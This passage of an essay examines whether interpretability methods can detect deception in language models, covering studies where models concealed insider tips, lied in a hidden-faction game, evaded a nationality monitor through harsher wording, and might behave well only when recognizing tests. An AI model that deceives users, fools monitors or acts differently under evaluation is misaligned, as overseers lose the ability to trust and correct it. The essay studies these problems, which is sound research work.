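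*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* borrows a distinction from animal research between planning to mislead and learning a behavior that happens to mislead. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, may be trying to trick its owner or may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly skeptical, that is some evidence for the simpler explanation. The same uncertainty applies to a model that developers trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language. This fooled the monitor, but the model may have planned to fool it or may have acquired a habit of harsh wording.

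The natural test is to change what the listener knows. Shkolnikov used a scenario in which a trading agent called Alpha acts on a confidential tip, and its manager, Amy, later receives a report. The models had to say whether Alpha had received non-public information. When Amy didn't already know, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when she did. This is better evidence of a plan to deceive than a false answer alone, since concealment only works on someone who doesn't already know.

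The effect was 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point for negatively framed ones. In an exploratory comparison, telling Alpha to maximize returns increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains. This looks more like playing a ruthless trader than pursuing profit, although the checks on whether the models understood the payoffs fell short of the required standard. Spelling out the tactic of concealment added 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen beyond the effect of giving a motive for it, so much of the plan came from the prompt.

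Shkolnikov measured answers rather than features, but the same prompts could test a feature. A feature that tracks a plan to mislead should be more active when Amy is uninformed, even if Alpha's reply is word for word the same.

### Features that stayed silent during a lie

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether features labeled "deception" respond when a model lies. The experiment adapted a party game with secret factions. The model received a made-up transcript of five rounds and the start of a sixth, in which it was the hidden leader of the minority faction. Other players then demanded to know its side, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. The rules included a ban on lying and a note that nobody enforced it.

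All 38 models lied at least once, though Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials. The rates are rough because the researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model.

The study then examined Gemma Scope SAE features whose automatic labels mentioned deception. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one feature, labeled as relating to secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. The study doesn't report how often each feature fired.

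For steering, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B and a version of the game about snails and slugs. They adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, dishonesty, identity and concealment, but the model kept claiming to be a snail. Setting the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either end of its range didn't stop the lie. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

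There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text. A feature labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. A feature for linking words in formal declarations unexpectedly produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.

DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the labels fail to detect or control strategic lying. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit other explanations. The features might track text about deceit, in which case they wouldn't activate on a reply such as "I am a Liberal", which doesn't mention deceit. They might also have gaps of the kind that absorption causes, with a feature for party games covering this sort of lie. Or the model might treat the game as fiction. If so, a "deception" feature was correct not to activate,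 because the prompt instructs the model to play ruthlessly to win, and someone who bluffs in a game that everybody has agreed to play isn't deceiving anyone in the sense that matters for safety.

Comparing a feature's activity on the rules of the game with its activity during the lie could help decide between these explanations. The rules mention deception several times, so a feature for the topic should fire while the model processes them, even if it does not fire during the lie.

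The study also claims success in using SAE features without relying on their labels. Across 149 prompts about insider trading, SAE activity patterns separated replies in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. But this grouping would not distinguish a model that made the trade and then confessed from one that lied about it. The features that best separated the groups had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Securities market regulation", which suggests they tracked trading.

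*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) steered the same Llama model with features for "dark triad" traits such as narcissism. It reports large effects on some antisocial tendencies but none on deception. With only five samples per condition, this is weak evidence that the steering doesn't affect deception. The paper also leaves open whether safety training made deception unusually hard to change.

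### When a conclusion depends on the label

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) draw a much larger conclusion from such labels. They told models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to focus on their own act of focusing, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. With any of three control prompts, they almost never did, except for Claude 4 Opus, which often still reported one.

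To test whether such reports are role-play, the researchers repeated the exercise with Llama 3.3 70B while steering features labeled for deception and role-play, then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" The model said yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed two to four of the features at once, and in 16% when they amplified them. They also tried the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. There, 44% of the model's answers were truthful when they suppressed the features, compared with 20% when they amplified them.

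Berg and colleagues reason that if the model were only performing when it claimed to have experiences, amplifying deception and role-play should have produced more such claims. Because it produced fewer, they suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences, though they don't claim that it is conscious.

The argument only works if the features track the model's own insincerity, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. One feature is labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", as is the feature in the same model that failed to stop the lie about being a snail. If suppressing this feature makes Llama honest about its experiences, it should also make Llama more honest in the snail game. The comparison isn't decisive, because the model was instructed to win the game. Another feature's label concerns keeping up a role-play by concealing an artificial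 nature. Amplifying such a feature should make a model hide that it is a machine, but under amplification the model typically called itself a machine or a program. Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the denials are false. It could equally mean that the labels don't describe the effects of steering with the features, as with the vectors that suppress the concept they detect.

The TruthfulQA result offers some independent support, since the features affect truthfulness on other topics. But both figures come from a steered model, so it is unclear whether suppression increased truthfulness or amplification reduced it. A model that repeats a popular misconception may also be mistaken rather than deceptive.

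Another explanation is that suppressing the features weakened the model's training to deny consciousness. Berg and colleagues checked whether the same steering released other content that training discourages, such as violent or sexual text, and found no systematic change. This counts against a general weakening of trained restrictions, but the steering could still have weakened the denials of consciousness specifically. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that removing the refusal direction increased introspective reports in other models, so refusal can limit what a model says about its own states even if the suppressed features have nothing to do with honesty. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out interference with trained denials. They also say that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which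 case suppressing role-play features wouldn't remove the imitation.

It's also possible that the steering merely favored short affirmative answers. The control prompts count against this, because suppression didn't produce claims of experience on them. One could test this directly by asking a question to which "yes" means denying experience.

The study reports no comparison with randomly chosen features, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 96% to 16% is specific to deception features. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found that removing 200 selected features at once had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but notes that in earlier work with larger groups, random features had about as much effect as selected ones.

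### Probes and the definitions behind them

Detecting deception may not require a theory of how words for mental states match internal variables. A probe trained on honest and deceptive replies can succeed whenever their activations differ consistently, for whatever reason. Proponents of the argument about two levels concede this. Refusal has a fairly simple internal counterpart, which also gives some grounds for optimism.

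The newest evidence on probes comes from *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which studied Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The probes appeared to do worse in larger models, but in the two sizes where the study checked this with more varied writing styles, the effect came from the method. The signal for deception was distributed rather than concentrated in one direction, so the paper suggests combining several weak classifiers from different layers. This is encouraging for detection, though it weakens the case for a single "deception direction". The paper also recommends that future tests go beyond models instructed to lie and include agents that have their own reason to deceive.

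A more modest plan is to look for replies that contradict something the model represents as true. This requires no account of plans or motives, and it would catch a reply that names another city when the model represents Paris as the capital of France. Part of the task is separating lies from ignorance, which ordinary probes do about as well as SAE features. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, the best single feature distinguished things the model had information about from things it didn't with an AUROC of 0.81. A probe reached 0.89, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

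But "Paris is the capital of France" is an easy case. It's much less clear that a model stores a readable judgment of whether a claim like "this safeguard is adequate" is true, since it may have to work that out on the spot. The plan would also miss a model that tells users what they want to hear regardless of whether it's true, because such a model needn't contradict anything it represents.

Any probe also learns the definition of deception that its makers used to label the examples. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts an output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model, and if a trusting listener acting on it would serve the model's instructions. This definition is practical because researchers can apply it without looking inside the model. By this standard, the false claim to be a snail is deception, even if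 the model was only playing a game. The chatbot's carefully chosen true statement that the last owner never had an accident is harder to classify, because whoever labels the training data has to decide whether a true sentence can communicate a false one.

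## Gall's mental faculties and the dispute over everyday mental categories

Researchers who train a deception probe take a category from everyday speech and look for where a network represents it. Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), a German physician who practiced in Vienna, did much the same with the human brain. His theory, which became known as phrenology, is now a standard example of pseudoscience. It failed in two ways, one of which is a much greater risk than the other for labels on directions in a language model.

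### How Gall found his faculties

Scholars in Gall's time usually divided the mind into a few general powers, such as perception, cognition and memory. Gall wanted to explain why people differ, and powers that everyone has don't help much with that. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, he hinted in a 1791 book that there might be more faculties than the traditional few, but he didn't name any. Five years later he was lecturing on his own system, and comparing skulls became his main method.

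Gall traced the idea to his schooldays. According to *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology*, a historical review, he recalled that classmates who were good at memorizing words often had bulging eyes, and he concluded that an area for verbal memory lay in the frontal lobes of the brain. He came to think that other faculties also had their own organs, which pressed on the skull and produced bumps and depressions. He believed one could therefore judge a person's vanity or destructiveness by feeling their head.

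To find an organ, Gall started with a conspicuous talent or trait. He looked for a feature shared by the heads of people with that trait, then collected more skulls and plaster casts that fitted. His final list had 27 faculties. Gall thought that humans shared 19 of them with animals and that only humans had the other eight, which included wit, poetic ability, religious instinct and firmness, according to *Johann Gaspar Spurzheim*, an article about his collaborator.

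Gall changed the list considerably over time. *Franz Joseph Gall's non‐cortical faculties and their organs* (Eling and Finger, 2019) traces the changes to his observations and to the feedback he received in Vienna and on a lecture tour between 1805 and 1807. Earlier versions placed several faculties in the brainstem. The final version placed 26 in the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, and the reproductive drive in the cerebellum at the back. Audiences were enthusiastic, and *An Account of Dr. Gall's System of Craniology*, printed in a London medical journal in 1806, describes the system as the favorite topic of the German literati during the previous summer.

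Collecting cases that fit a theory is a poor way to test it. If 20 of a school's 200 boys have an excellent memory for words, 50 have prominent eyes, and the two traits are unrelated, we would expect about five boys to have both. Those five could convince a classmate that the traits are linked, even though prominent eyes are just as common among the other boys (45 of 180) as among the good memorizers (5 of 20). Gall could have discovered this only by also counting the boys who didn't fit.

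### A wrong place and a wrong division

Young, in *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, opens his chapter on Gall with a definition of phrenology, according to which modern psychology rejects the faculties and modern neurology has disproved the locations Gall assigned to them. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson name the two steps that went wrong. Decomposition is dividing what a system does into simpler activities, and localization is assigning each activity to a part of the system. Gall's decomposition was his list of 27 faculties, and his localization was the map of their organs.

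Most of the scientific dispute was over whether Gall's faculties had separate locations in the brain. Gall's best-known critic, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens, removed parts of animals' brains and concluded that the cerebral hemispheres work as a whole. In *Phrenology Examined*, an 1846 review of Flourens's book, self-described phrenologists promised to give up the doctrine if he could show them their error. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. This made localization respectable again, though it gave no evidence for faculties such as wit or firmness.

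A successful localization wouldn't have helped them either. Suppose a surgeon finds a small region whose damage leaves people unable to write verse but still able to write good prose. The region might store the sounds of words, in which case the same patients would also have trouble with puns and advertising jingles. The surgeon would be right that poetry depends on the region, but the brain would still have no organ of poetic ability like the one Gall proposed. A similar study could find a region for writing thank-you letters, because almost any activity depends on some parts of the brain more than on others.

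Something similar can happen in a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe research on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for rhyming words became active before the model wrote the line leading up to the rhyme. Someone looking for whatever the model needs to write verse could find these features, label them "poetic ability", and show that suppressing them ruins the model's couplets. "Word to rhyme with" would be a better label, but that experiment alone wouldn't reveal this.

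Localization can still be worth trying. *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* grants that many brain-imaging studies draw hasty conclusions from thin evidence, but it defends localization as a research heuristic, relying heavily on Bechtel and Richardson. A rough division of the mind gives researchers something to look for, and they can use a poor fit between the division and the brain to work out what to revise. The method goes wrong when they change only where they place the faculties in the brain and keep the same list of faculties.

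### Revising mental categories in neuroscience

Brain imaging raised Gall's problem again in a more careful form. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack criticized a common pattern of reasoning that he called reverse inference. A study finds that a region is active during some task, recalls that earlier studies found the region active during fear, and concludes that the task frightened people. How good this reasoning is depends on what else activates the region. If *M* is the mental process and *A* is activity in the region, Bayes' theorem gives

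$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(A \mid M)\,P(M) + P(A \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

Suppose the region is active in 80% of tasks that involve fear and 40% of those that don't, and that one task in ten involves fear. Activity in the region then raises the probability that a task involves fear from 10% to only 18%, because 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36) ≈ 0.18.

Anthropic's reading of the "guilt and shame" feature in Claude Mythos Preview was an inference of this kind. Assessing it requires knowing how often the feature fires when the model is not treating its own action as wrong. Developers are better placed to find this out than neuroscientists, since they can run an SAE on as much text as they like. But they still need an independent way to identify those cases.

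The formula also assumes that *M* is a valid category. If "fear" covers several processes, or only part of one, even a precise value of P(M | A) describes a badly chosen category. Poldrack and others therefore argued that neuroscience needs to improve not only its brain maps but also its cognitive ontology, meaning its list of mental processes and how they are related.

In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston recommended that when a brain region responds in several tasks that psychologists describe in different terms, researchers should look for a more abstract label that explains all of the responses. This approach suits the drinks feature in Llama 3.1, since "something a person is drinking" covers wine, coffee and poison. But a label can become so abstract that it rules nothing out, as when a describing model described an SAE feature as being for nouns in general.

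Michael Anderson went further in *After Phrenology* (2014). He argued that the brain reuses the same regions for very different tasks, and proposed describing each region by its activity across many kinds of task instead of by a single function. Researchers could describe a feature the same way, by measuring its activity on text about fraud trials, fictional villains, honest mistakes and so on. This profile would be more accurate than the label "deception", but someone would have to choose the kinds of text, and an engineer deciding whether to shut down a model would still have to decide what the numbers mean.

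There may also be no single correct division. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists describe the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and that none of these descriptions is the true one. They recommend judging a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This standard is sensible, and it makes the category claim easier to defend, since "deception" needn't be the only good way to group a model's internal states. But if the purpose is to catch a model lying in a new setting, a label that works only in the old one still fails the standard.

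### Where the comparison with Gall breaks down

The comparison with Gall is fair up to a point. Like him, researchers who make steering vectors start with a word. He chose a trait and looked at the heads of people who had it, and they choose a trait and average activations over examples of it. Researchers who search an SAE for a "deception" feature learn the dictionary before bringing in the word, but they then keep the feature that fits best out of a million or more, and they often publish the texts on which it fits best.

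The comparison with Gall fails because researchers can run experiments on models that he never ran on brains. Gall and Spurzheim dissected dead animals and refrained from operating on living ones, so they never changed an organ to see whether the trait changed. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a direction in a running model and see the result within seconds. They can also repeat an experiment exactly, with the same weights, prompt and random numbers, and change one thing at a time. Neuroscientists can't do this with a person, because the person will remember the first attempt.

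These advantages make it much easier to avoid Gall's error about location. If a direction had no connection to a model's lies, a comparison with unsteered replies and random directions would soon show it. The advantages help less with the error about division, because an intervention shows that a direction contributes to the labeled behavior but not that the behavior forms one category for the network. Repeating the experiment on verse many times could also give the same misleading result each time.

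### What human text gives a network reason to represent

The third difference from Gall does bear on the division, and it is the strongest argument for human categories. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and people explain one another's behavior with words like "lie", "flatter" and "refuse". A network that groups cases the way those words do should therefore predict the text better.

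In a story, Anna burns a letter, and when her brother later asks whether any mail came for him, she says no. That evening he finds a scrap of the envelope in the stove and says to her, "You ...". A network that represents only the mood of the scene might give the word "lied" a probability of 0.2. One that represents what Anna did, what her brother knew and what she told him might give it 0.8. If the next word is "lied", the loss on it is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 for the first network and −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 for the second. Stories, court reports and advice columns contain many such passages. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so it should favor internal states that distinguish lies from honest mistakes.

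Goldstein and Levinstein use this kind of argument against the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns of words without representing anything. The objection is that training rewards a model only for predicting the next word. They reply that representing the world can help it do so, as some grasp of physics would help it predict the words of a physics textbook. They also compare training with natural selection. On one family of theories, a toad's brain state represents small, dark moving things because toads with such states caught more flies. Similarly, a state in a network could represent deceit because training kept it for tracking deceit in text.

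A language model would predict text less accurately if it did not capture the distinctions that writers care about, which is a reason to expect some of its features to match human concepts. Gall had no similar argument for the brain. Brains evolved before anyone wrote about vanity or firmness, and there is no reason to expect natural selection to have produced parts that match those words.

There is also some evidence that models learn human categories rather than bare words. Goldstein and Levinstein report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku the same core features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that separate circuitry handles the last step into a particular language. They also describe a test of what GPT-4 counts as a mop. Its judgments depended more on an object's structure and how somebody used it than on what its maker had intended, as people's judgments do. (The researchers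 who ran the test hesitated to conclude that GPT-4 contains a causal model of mops, because they had looked only at its answers.)

One limit of the argument is that a network may predict well enough from simpler cues. For example, a confident denial in a crime novel is often false, so genre alone helps predict that somebody lied. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge evidence that models sometimes rely on large collections of narrow rules. A network with fifty such rules for fifty kinds of lie might predict as well as one with a general category for lying.

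Another limit is that a network could learn a category from text even if the category doesn't explain anything about people. Horoscopes are full of statements about Scorpios, so a network that learned to represent "typical Scorpio" would predict horoscopes better. The label "Scorpio" would accurately describe a real category in the network, even though people born under that sign have no special character. In the same way, a network could have a category of deception because people write about deception, whether or not the category helps explain what people do or what the network does.

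### Representing deceit and being deceitful

Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries the representation, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. "Feature" can mean either one. A direction whose content is deceit only represents deceit, in the way that a map symbol represents a church.

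A network could represent deceit without being deceitful, just as a novelist can write a flatterer's lines without flattering anyone. It could also be deceitful without representing deceit. A small child can deny having eaten the cake before he has any concept of lying. He needs only some sense of what his mother doesn't know and what will happen if she finds out. Chalmers allows that a sycophantic model might have an explicit goal of being sycophantic, in which case the concept of sycophancy would also be active, but he finds no clear evidence of this in the published results.

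The argument from training on text supports the idea that networks represent deceit, but extending it to a model's own deceit requires a further assumption. The most plausible one is that a chatbot writes its replies with the machinery it learned for predicting other speakers. If a state that tracks "this speaker is lying" helps the network continue Anna's dialogue, the same state might be active, and have the same effect, when the speaker is the model itself. The "sycophantic praise" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fits this account, since it activates on flattery in other people's dialogue and also causes Claude to flatter, but the "deception" features that were mostly inactive while Gemma lied in a party game do not.

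The best argument for human categories is weaker for behavior that a model acquired after it had learned to predict text than for concepts that help it predict text, such as villains in novels. In this later training, developers reward some replies over others. A misleading reply can earn a high reward because the user liked it, and nothing in this process requires the model to classify the reply as misleading. The model that learned to describe loan applicants of certain nationalities in harsher language may be such a case. Developers would most like to detect habits of this kind.

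### What would make an internal state a belief

A model can be deceitful only if it can have something like beliefs and aims, and philosophers disagree about what that takes. The answer determines what a direction would have to do for the label "deception" to be accurate.

On one common view, a state is a belief because of its role, meaning what brings it about and what it leads to. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. The state should:

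- carry information about the world;
- have effects on behavior;
- take part in recognizable reasoning;
- have a structure that mirrors what it represents;
- result from some process of selection.

They argue that language models meet all five to a fair degree. On structure, for example, GPT-3 could answer questions about southerly and westerly directions after being given grids labeled only with northerly and easterly ones. This suggests that it had learned how the four are related.

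Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have them. Agents built on language models carry out long plans, and this behavior is easy to describe in terms of goals. But users supply those goals, and a slight change of wording can make a model behave quite differently. One possible reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and says different things because it doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply defends the claim that the model has beliefs by assuming that it lies, so it can't also be used as evidence that the model lies.

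Chalmers reduces most theories of mental content to two principles: a state represents what it carries information about, and a state represents what it helps the system deal with. These correspond closely to the detection claim and the control claim. He notes that the first principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while the second often leaves several interpretations open. Deception is also an abstract concept, so a "deception" label needs evidence of both detection and control, and even then more than one interpretation may remain possible.

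He also warns that generalizations about human psychology may not hold for AI systems. He expects any system with beliefs and desires to tend to do what it believes will achieve what it desires, because that is part of what the words mean. But people who lie also often feel uneasy, avoid the subject and try to keep their stories consistent, and none of this follows from the bare idea of causing a false belief. A label taken from ordinary language encourages us to expect these traits in AI systems too.

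Daniel Dennett's view requires less of a system's internals. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that data contain a pattern if one can describe them more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description makes some mistakes. For example, "the digits alternate between 0 and 1, except in three places" is much shorter than a list of a thousand digits. He held that beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in behavior. On this view, if "it is trying to hide the accident from the buyer" predicts thousands of a chatbot's replies, the description is true, even if no single direction inside the model matches it.

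This view allows for rival patterns. "It hides faults from buyers" and "it avoids alarming words" might predict all recorded conversations equally well, and Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which is right. The difference still matters to a developer, because the two descriptions predict different behavior from the chatbot when a fault has a harmless-sounding name.

Some philosophers expect such descriptions to fail altogether. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that folk psychology is a theory, that it explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness, and that neuroscience may replace it as chemistry replaced phlogiston. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon later gave an argument based on neural networks. They said people ordinarily think of beliefs as separate items. Someone can acquire one belief while keeping the rest, and can go to the kitchen because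 she believes there is cake there rather than because of her other beliefs about kitchens. The three philosophers trained a small network to judge 16 simple statements true or false, and noted that every weight helped to store every statement. They concluded that if human memory works this way, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

Later work on much larger networks complicates this. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers found activations in the middle layers of GPT-J that were important for placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and then edited the model so that it placed the tower in Rome. The edited model also began to recommend flying to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit changed one belief. But a person with that belief would complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, and the model did not. Facts in a language model therefore seem more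 separable than Ramsey, Stich and Garon's example suggests, but less separable than common sense assumes. Chalmers answers elimination more generally by arguing that someone might predict a system's every action from its algorithm and still not know why it acted, or notice what many of its actions have in common.

A different challenge comes from holism, the view that an expression gets its meaning from its relations to other expressions. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers the rival idea that SAE features are basic units from which a model composes the meanings of words. This idea is appealing partly because an SAE can rebuild an activation by adding up features. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical. We could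 then rebuild many words from a shared stock of columns, but the columns would have nothing to do with what the words mean.

People can often interpret SAE features, unlike paper columns, and Grindrod accepts that this favors the rival idea. He then looks at what happened when a small network read the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about growing grim. Four features were noticeably active. One responded to forms of "grow", and the others to the ending "-ing", first-person contexts, and verbs to do with the body. The first carries nearly all of the meaning, so the analysis shows little more than that "growing" means growing.

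Grindrod prefers to treat features as meaningful items alongside words in a network of similarities. The label "deception" would then fit a direction because it lies close to features for fraud, bluffing and disguise. Two models could share the concept even if their activation spaces had different dimensions, provided its neighbors were the same in both. Researchers can measure these similarities, but they are weak evidence about a model's conduct. "Honest" and "dishonest" appear in much the same sentences, so they may well be neighbors too, and a monitor has to distinguish them.

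In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object to identifying beliefs by listing the marks of a belief and finding an internal state that has them. Their best example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A defense lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, and plan everything she says around that, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe trained on true and false sentences can't distinguish the two, because both guide what a system says. Distinguishing them requires changing the evidence and the stakes separately and seeing what changes in response.

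They cite a dispute in neuroscience for support. In 2017 John Krakauer and colleagues argued that studying neural circuits is no substitute for studying behavior, just as nobody would discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. Their paper also describes electric fish whose brains respond to disturbances in the surrounding electric field. Scientists realized that prey produce narrow disturbances and other fish produce wide ones only after watching the fish catch prey. When the scientists then tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

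For language models, Friedman and Duede propose systematic studies of behavior that vary the prompts, tools, earlier conversation and training. In one study they cite, researchers asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and gave them a choice of utensils. After the models debated the subject or read about it, many of their stated views shifted, and so did their choices. A developer can use this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

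The car dealer's chatbot supports Friedman and Duede's case, since nobody would have labeled its direction "deception" after testing it on misprints and fiction. But people want to look inside a model partly because its behavior may be misleading. A model that recognizes a test can behave well during the test, and Friedman and Duede admit that studies of behavior will have to allow for this. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 addressed the problem using the model's internal representations of "evaluation awareness", but the result could be interpreted in more than one way.

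## Tests of whether a label names a category the network uses

The clearest case of researchers replacing a human category with one that fits a network better comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own color. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small network, OthelloGPT, to continue lists of moves with a legal one. The training data contained only moves, not pictures or descriptions of the board. They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and non-linear ones did well, so the network seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

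### Black and white, or mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probes but changed the labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Method of reading the board | Accuracy, worst to best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 34–37% |
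| Guessing each square's most common state | 62% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 62–75% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 63–99% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 91–99.6% |

Averaged over a full game, about 46% of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would score about 46 + 27 = 73%. The linear probe for black and white scored 75%, so it had learned almost nothing about color.

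The reason is that color depends on a product. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The color k, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$k = m \cdot t$$

A disc's color is the product of m and t. A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of the two but can't multiply them, and neither one alone determines the color. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network has little need to compute the product, because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's.

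Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board by adding a "mine" direction to the activations for one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. But an earlier, more complicated edit based on the non-linear probe for black and white had done nearly as well, with 0.12 errors. Steering alone would not have shown which label was better, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. Better evidence comes from the network's attention heads. Some attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so they switch between black and white on every turn.

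Even this label doesn't describe everything the network does. Late in the game, OthelloGPT often computed the legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board correctly, so it may have a shortcut for nearly full boards. Editing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves at that stage, so it probably used both the board representation and the shortcut.

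### Cases on which two labels disagree

If the researchers had tested only positions with black to move, a linear probe labeled "black" would have scored about 99%, because "black" and "mine" apply to exactly the same discs in those positions. On white's turns, the probe would have called nearly every black disc white, and testing a million more positions with black to move wouldn't have revealed the problem.

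One way to test a label is to write down a rival label, find inputs on which the two predict different things, and check which prediction is right. These inputs have to be collected deliberately. If "sycophancy" and "praise" disagree on 2% of ordinary texts, a random sample of 200 contains only about four useful cases, and the two labels will get almost the same score. For example, a user might submit a good poem and say that only cowards are polite about poetry. A reply that harshly criticizes the poem to please her is sycophantic but contains no praise. In the opposite case, a user asks for an honest opinion of an excellent poem and the reply praises it sincerely.

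This procedure can only choose among labels that somebody has thought of. Researchers could reject "black" in favor of "mine" only after considering "mine", and Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The choice sometimes also depends on our preferred notation. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Gravity depends on the squared distance, so a network that computes gravity may have no use for the plain distance, even though we could call the neuron a distorted representation of it.

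### Whether an explanation survives an intervention

Before SAEs became common, researchers had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the explanations that had scored best in that project. For each one, they wrote sentences containing words that fitted the explanation and checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected words on which the neuron fired and checked whether the explanation covered them.

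The neurons fired on 64% of the words that matched their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the words on which the neurons fired. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The original scoring missed such errors because it used only ten excerpts, five of them random. If a neuron fires on "2000" but its explanation says "2000 and 2001", the mistake shows up only when an excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", five random excerpts will reveal the mistake about 0.5% of the time.

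Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used the neurons as the explanations implied. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons represent the year, giving them the values they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, swapping the values of neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as swapping those of neurons chosen at random. Choosing neurons by the tokens they fired on produced a much larger effect, so some neurons did matter for these tasks, but the explanations were poor at identifying them.

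These results concern neurons, and SAE features should do better because they are easier to interpret. The method is also hard to extend to mental words, since it needs a task that the model always gets right and a definite answer that the swap should produce. Shkolnikov's scenario with the manager Amy comes close to meeting these requirements. One could take a feature's value from a run in which Amy doesn't know about the tip, insert it into a run in which she does, and see whether the model becomes more inclined to conceal the tip.

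Vague wording makes it unclear what would count as an error in any such test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which may or may not cover lasagna. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English.

### Labels written from the output

Most labels describe the text on which a feature fires. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) instead bases labels on how a feature affects the model's output. One method multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for each possible next token, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Another amplifies the feature on a few random prompts and lists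 the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then describes the list.

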